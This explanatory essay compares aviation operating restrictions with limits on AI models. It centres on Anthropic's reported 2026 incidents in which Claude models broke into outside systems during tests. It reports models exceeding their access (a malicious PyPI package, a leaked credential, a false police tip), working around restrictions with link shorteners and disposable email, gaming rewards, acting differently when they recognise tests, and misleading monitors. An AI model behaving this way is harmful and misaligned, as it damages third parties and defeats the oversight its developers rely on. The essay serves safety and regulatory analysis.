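On 30 July 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, disclosed three incidents in which versions of Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In September it disclosed a fourth, which had happened in January. All four happened during cybersecurity tests in which Claude had to find a secret hidden on a target machine. Anthropic had switched off Claude's safeguards against hacking, as is standard in such tests. Claude was told that there was no internet access, but an outside partner had left the connection open through a setup mistake.

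In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password or key that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company responded by pausing outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own tests. It also paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments, the automated exercises in which a model learns from rewards. Most of this work resumed once the company added a monitor that blocks suspicious actions as they happen, but some exercises stayed paused until staff could review them. The nearest aviation equivalent is an order to inspect each aircraft before its next flight.

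In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported milder cases, some on US government websites. In one case, a smaller model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder (Fortune, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). Anthropic cut live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, 2026).

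### Six conditions

Aircraft restrictions were easiest to defend when six conditions held.

| Condition | An aircraft case that met it | A case that did not |
|---|---|---|
| The fault acts only in conditions that crews can avoid | Radio altimeters near 5G transmitters | The Osprey's gears |
| Engineers can put a ceiling on its rate | The R22's rotor strikes, by 2008 | The Electra in March 1960 |
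| Someone can check that crews obey the limit | Landings at listed airports | The Voepass aircraft's unlogged fault |
| The machine does not respond to the limit | Every aircraft type | None |
| An authority can impose the limit on every copy | Any type under an AD | The DC-10's cargo door in 1972 |
| A repair is in prospect | The 787's compressor blades | The Osprey, whose new gears will take until the 2030s |

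Authorities have sometimes managed without one or two of these conditions. With AI, most of them are in doubt at once, though a few are easier to meet than they were for aircraft.

### Avoiding the dangerous conditions

Isolation from the internet is the limit on AI systems most like the list of 5G airports. A technician can check the connection before a test begins, and a model with no connection can't upload anything, whatever its reasons for trying. Anthropic believes the four break-ins would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended.

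The fault seems to extend beyond the tests. In its September assessment, Anthropic attributed the incidents to biased reasoning, in which the model explained away evidence that its targets were real, and to recklessness in finishing a task. It had seen milder forms of these habits elsewhere, for instance when another Claude model justified price-fixing in a business simulation. The police tip also came from outside the hacking exercises, after Anthropic had asked the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages.

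The false tip suggests that limits aimed mainly at cybersecurity tests covered too little, though it is not evidence that the new limits failed, because it dates from 18 July, before they were imposed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that some misbehaviour may appear only in certain contexts and be harder to find than the company expects. When the FAA restricted the 787's flights far from airports, engineers could name the thrust, temperature and altitude that made the blades vibrate. Nobody can yet name the conditions that produce a model's bad reasoning, so a limit on its tools is easier to defend than a limit on its topics.

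Many customers want a model because it can use the internet. For them, cutting every connection would come close to withdrawing the model, much as barring ATRs from icing conditions came close to grounding them during a Chicago winter.

### Putting a ceiling on the rate

EASA's method needs a catastrophe rate, and the Anthropic incidents give very different rates depending on what we count. The three July incidents comprised six runs. Anthropic found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, a rate of about 1 run in 23,500. It later searched 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found only the four known incidents, which comprised seven runs, a rate of about 1 in 69 million. When researchers simulated an exercise with no solution inside its permitted scope, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful about 80% of the time.

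EASA does not allow a defect's risk to be averaged over unaffected aircraft. By the same rule, the figure of 1 in 69 million would be unacceptable, because the model had no comparable opportunity in most of those transcripts. The useful rate would cover only runs with an open connection and a task that the model could not finish legitimately. Anthropic has not published the number of such runs.

AI has one large advantage here, because a company can test a model thousands of times with and without a limit, a controlled experiment that aviation authorities cannot run. Anthropic's researchers also restarted the incidents partway through, changed the model's input and observed what it did next, which an accident investigator cannot do with a flight.

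Common faults show up quickly in such tests. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still took the harmful actions in about 30% of the simulated runs, and a model with a 30% failure rate has under a 3% chance of ten clean runs in a row. Rare faults take far more runs to rule out. By the three-over-N formula, showing that a rate is below one in a million takes 3 million clean runs. The incident runs each lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so 3 million of them would take at least 30 million hours of model time. A company can run many copies at once, but it probably couldn't complete that many runs for every model and every kind of task.

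A more basic difficulty is that a model, unlike a wing, may behave differently when it believes it is being tested. In the simulated runs, the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is therefore unsure how far the 30% applies to the real world. Tests could also understate the risk, since a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in service.

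Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether advanced AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish test scores, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on the tests. She thinks the risk is hard to bound with confidence even over months, which is about as long as EASA's table allows for many defects.

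METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reached a similar view of Anthropic's evidence. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models as of July was low. But they gave the models' limited abilities as the main reason, ahead of the company's safeguards or training, and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. An aviation authority would be in a similar position if it thought an aircraft was probably safe but was not confident that its inspection would find a crack.

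### Checking that the limit holds

A computer can record everything a model does, which no flight recorder can do for a crew. But records help only if somebody reads them, as the stored alerts at Voepass showed. Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts, so the January break-in went unnoticed until August. The Philadelphia police website marked the false tip as spam, and the police did not know about it until Anthropic told them in October, nearly twelve weeks later.

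The model's own reasoning can also mislead the monitor. When Anthropic tested several monitors against the three July incidents, its new live monitors caught such behaviour reliably, but one that reads the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the PyPI incident. Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation, and the monitor treated this as true. People make similar mistakes. In the 2015 inspection of the 777 fan blade, an inspector attributed a mark to paint, and Anthropic's staff have sometimes dismissed warnings about flawed training exercises as false alarms.

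Outsiders can usually check an aircraft too. Outside scrutiny of AI is newer and depends more on the company's permission. The October review by Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's own risk report, and the company could veto publication or remove passages. It removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. The FAA, by contrast, forbids its staff to show a manufacturer the draft of an order. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive unpublished data. Anthropic could still remove confidential material, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. Regulators could reasonably ask for at least that much before accepting a restriction in place of a halt.

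### A machine that looks for a way round

The largest difference between the two fields is that an AI system can look for ways around a restriction, which a compressor blade cannot do when the flight manual forbids a certain speed. Anthropic described most of the behaviour in its October report as persistence, in which Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping". In some cases the model used link-shortening services to get past limits on a web-fetching tool. In others it found a way to reach data that a site had put behind a fee or an access token.

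Mythos 5 was just as persistent in the PyPI incident. It needed an email address to register, which required a phone number. It tried to find money to buy a number and failed, so it looked for and found a free disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked.

Repeated attempts change the arithmetic. Suppose a barrier stops 99.9% of attempts to get past it. That sounds excellent, and for a fault that tests the barrier once it would be. If a model makes 1,000 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

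**1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%**

Engineers can treat a thrust limit as reducing the failure rate by some fixed factor, but a restriction on a persistent model may get weaker the longer a task lasts, because the model can keep trying to get around it. A model that learns from each failed attempt would succeed more often than one that only repeats its attempts.

Training can make the problem worse. If a company rewards a model for finishing tasks while a monitor blocks certain actions, the model may learn to evade the monitor instead of avoiding the actions. Anthropic says it modified the monitor in its training exercises to avoid encouraging this. Aircraft don't learn to evade restrictions, but people in aviation have evaded rules, as Voepass pilots did when they left faults out of the log.

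Not every suspect model is trying to escape its limits. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence and no goal beyond the assigned exercise in the incidents. One model stopped its attack when it realised that its target was real, although in most reruns it carried on. Another became much less likely to proceed when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Instructions therefore have some effect. But a limit that consists only of an instruction to the model is weaker than the 2018 emergency AD on the 737 MAX, because the suspect system itself has to obey the instruction. The AD was addressed to pilots, who were separate from the faulty software.

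### Reaching every copy

A company that runs a model on its own computers can restrict every customer's access almost at once. By comparison, the A320 correction needed a mechanic at each of nearly 6,000 aircraft, though airlines finished it within days. If anyone can download a model, neither the developer nor an authority can reliably find the copies. An order could still bind companies that offer the model as a service, much as an AD binds only the aircraft within an authority's jurisdiction.

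The legal powers to restrict or withdraw an AI model are newer than the technical means of doing so. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act against providers of general-purpose models. *Article 93*, whose official wording is on the AI Act Service Desk, says the Commission may, "where necessary and appropriate", request a provider to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". Restricting a model corresponds roughly to an operating restriction on an aircraft, and withdrawing or recalling it to a grounding.

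Article 101 of the Act allows the Commission to fine providers that fail to comply with its request. Before making a request, the Commission may choose to hold a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider of one of the most powerful models offers to reduce a risk during that dialogue, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the case. The FAA's gentlemen's agreement over the DC-10's cargo door had no such provision, and an aircraft whose door had been only partly corrected later crashed near Paris.

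Article 93 of the AI Act requires an evaluation that raises "serious and substantiated concern" before the Commission can ask for measures to reduce a systemic risk. On its face, the clause about restricting or withdrawing a model lacks that condition. No one has tested how easily the Commission could use that clause on early evidence. A separate power, described in AI Act Service Desk's *Article 83*, lets national authorities restrict or withdraw high-risk AI systems, but it deals with failings such as missing documents and registration.

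All four break-ins took place during tests, and Article 93 refers to making a model available on the market. A market restriction probably would not stop a company from testing or using a model internally. An AD that covered only aircraft carrying paying passengers would leave a similar gap, though test flights seldom endanger people who do not know they are involved.

In the United States such powers are still under discussion, and the standard of proof would matter a great deal. EASA, for comparison, can act on a calculation before anyone has been hurt. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays a complaint from Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, that a bill the company had drafted for Congress seemed to set an enormously high bar for blocking any company's system. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the company could have handled the matter better.

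The restrictions currently in effect are mostly voluntary. Anthropic acted on its own, like the Japanese airlines that parked their 787s before the FAA's order, but no order followed in Anthropic's case.

### The prospect of a repair

Developers have repaired some AI faults quickly. In February 2026 Anthropic noticed that a model in training was gaming its rewards, for instance by writing notes to an imaginary reviewer. The company discarded three days of training, corrected the exercises and continued from an earlier version. Pratt & Whitney made a similar repair when it restored the A220 engine's old software.

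Anthropic has also run an experiment similar to the Electra's wind tunnel tests. Its researchers suspected that badly designed exercises were teaching models to cheat, so they trained a model on 80 real exercises with such flaws. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. Neither the same model before this training nor several released models behaved as badly. This is good evidence that flawed exercises can cause such behaviour, but it does not establish that they caused the July incidents, for which the company found no single root cause.

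Showing that a repair has worked is harder. Lockheed's pilots could dive an Electra with a weakened engine mount and see that the flutter did not come back. A model that passes the tests added after an incident may have lost the fault or only learned to pass those tests. The usual remedy is also a new model, which misbehaves less often in the known situations but has hardly any record in others. The 787's new blades, by contrast, went into the same engines on the same aircraft, so most of what airlines had learned about both still applied.

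### Acting early on weak evidence

There is still a good argument for restricting suspect AI systems, because a restriction, like the 787's distance limit, lets a company act on evidence too weak to justify a halt. Anthropic said its October incidents had minimal effects. A company could cut web access for its tests within days over a false tip that ended up in a spam folder, but it would not withdraw its main product worldwide. If a halt were the only option, companies would probably not respond to such warnings at all.

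A restriction also preserves useful work, some of it on safety. Security teams use these models to find flaws before attackers do. Companies discover misbehaviour through tests, so stopping all tests would be like grounding an aircraft and barring inspectors from it. However, researchers can still study a model in isolation after a company withdraws it from public use, and more cheaply than an airline can fly a grounded type.

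A restriction should burden someone who can fix the fault. Pausing training exercises slows a company's next model, which gives the company a reason to repair the exercises, just as the 787's longer routes gave airlines a reason to press for new blades. Adding a line to a model's instructions burdens the company so little that it creates no such pressure.

### When a limit reassures too much

The MAX shows the danger of a light restriction based on a poor understanding of the fault, and Anthropic's account of its incidents changed in a similar way. In July it described them as closer to operational failures, because the models had apparently believed they were attacking a simulation. If that had been right, sealing the test environments and giving the models accurate information might have been enough. By September Anthropic had concluded that it should not have relied so heavily on what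 the models wrote about their beliefs. When researchers made it clearer to Mythos 5 that its surroundings were real, it mostly carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

One reply is to choose limits that don't depend on the diagnosis. The Electra's speed limit helped against several possible faults, as does isolating a model from the internet. But the FAA first set the Electra's limit at a speed the accident aircraft had not exceeded, and AI developers can misjudge a barrier just as badly. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had escaped a sealed test environment through a previously unknown flaw. Anthropic has since admitted that it relied largely on one layer of protection where it needed several. More layers help if the same trick does not defeat them all.

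Time limits would be another safeguard. EASA's table sets a deadline for dealing with a known defect. Anthropic's published measures include conditions for resuming work, but no date by which a restricted model must be repaired or withdrawn. Without a usable failure rate, nobody can calculate that deadline properly, but a regulator could still set a short one by judgement and make the company argue for more time.

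The period should end sooner if the company releases a more capable model. An Electra did not become faster while it was under a speed limit. Jurkovic and colleagues judged the July models low-risk mainly because their capabilities were limited, and that reason weakens with each release. In its November review, METR also judged the risk from those models to be low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

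The aviation figures are also based on the assumption that a catastrophe has a limited size. EASA will tolerate a 10% chance of losing an aircraft somewhere in a large fleet while airlines make repairs. That may be defensible when the worst outcome is one crash, after which the authority can ground the rest. Anthropic's risk report distinguishes reversible threats from irreversible ones. A 10% allowance would be far too high for an irreversible threat, and the FAA's habit of tightening a limit after the next failure would not help.
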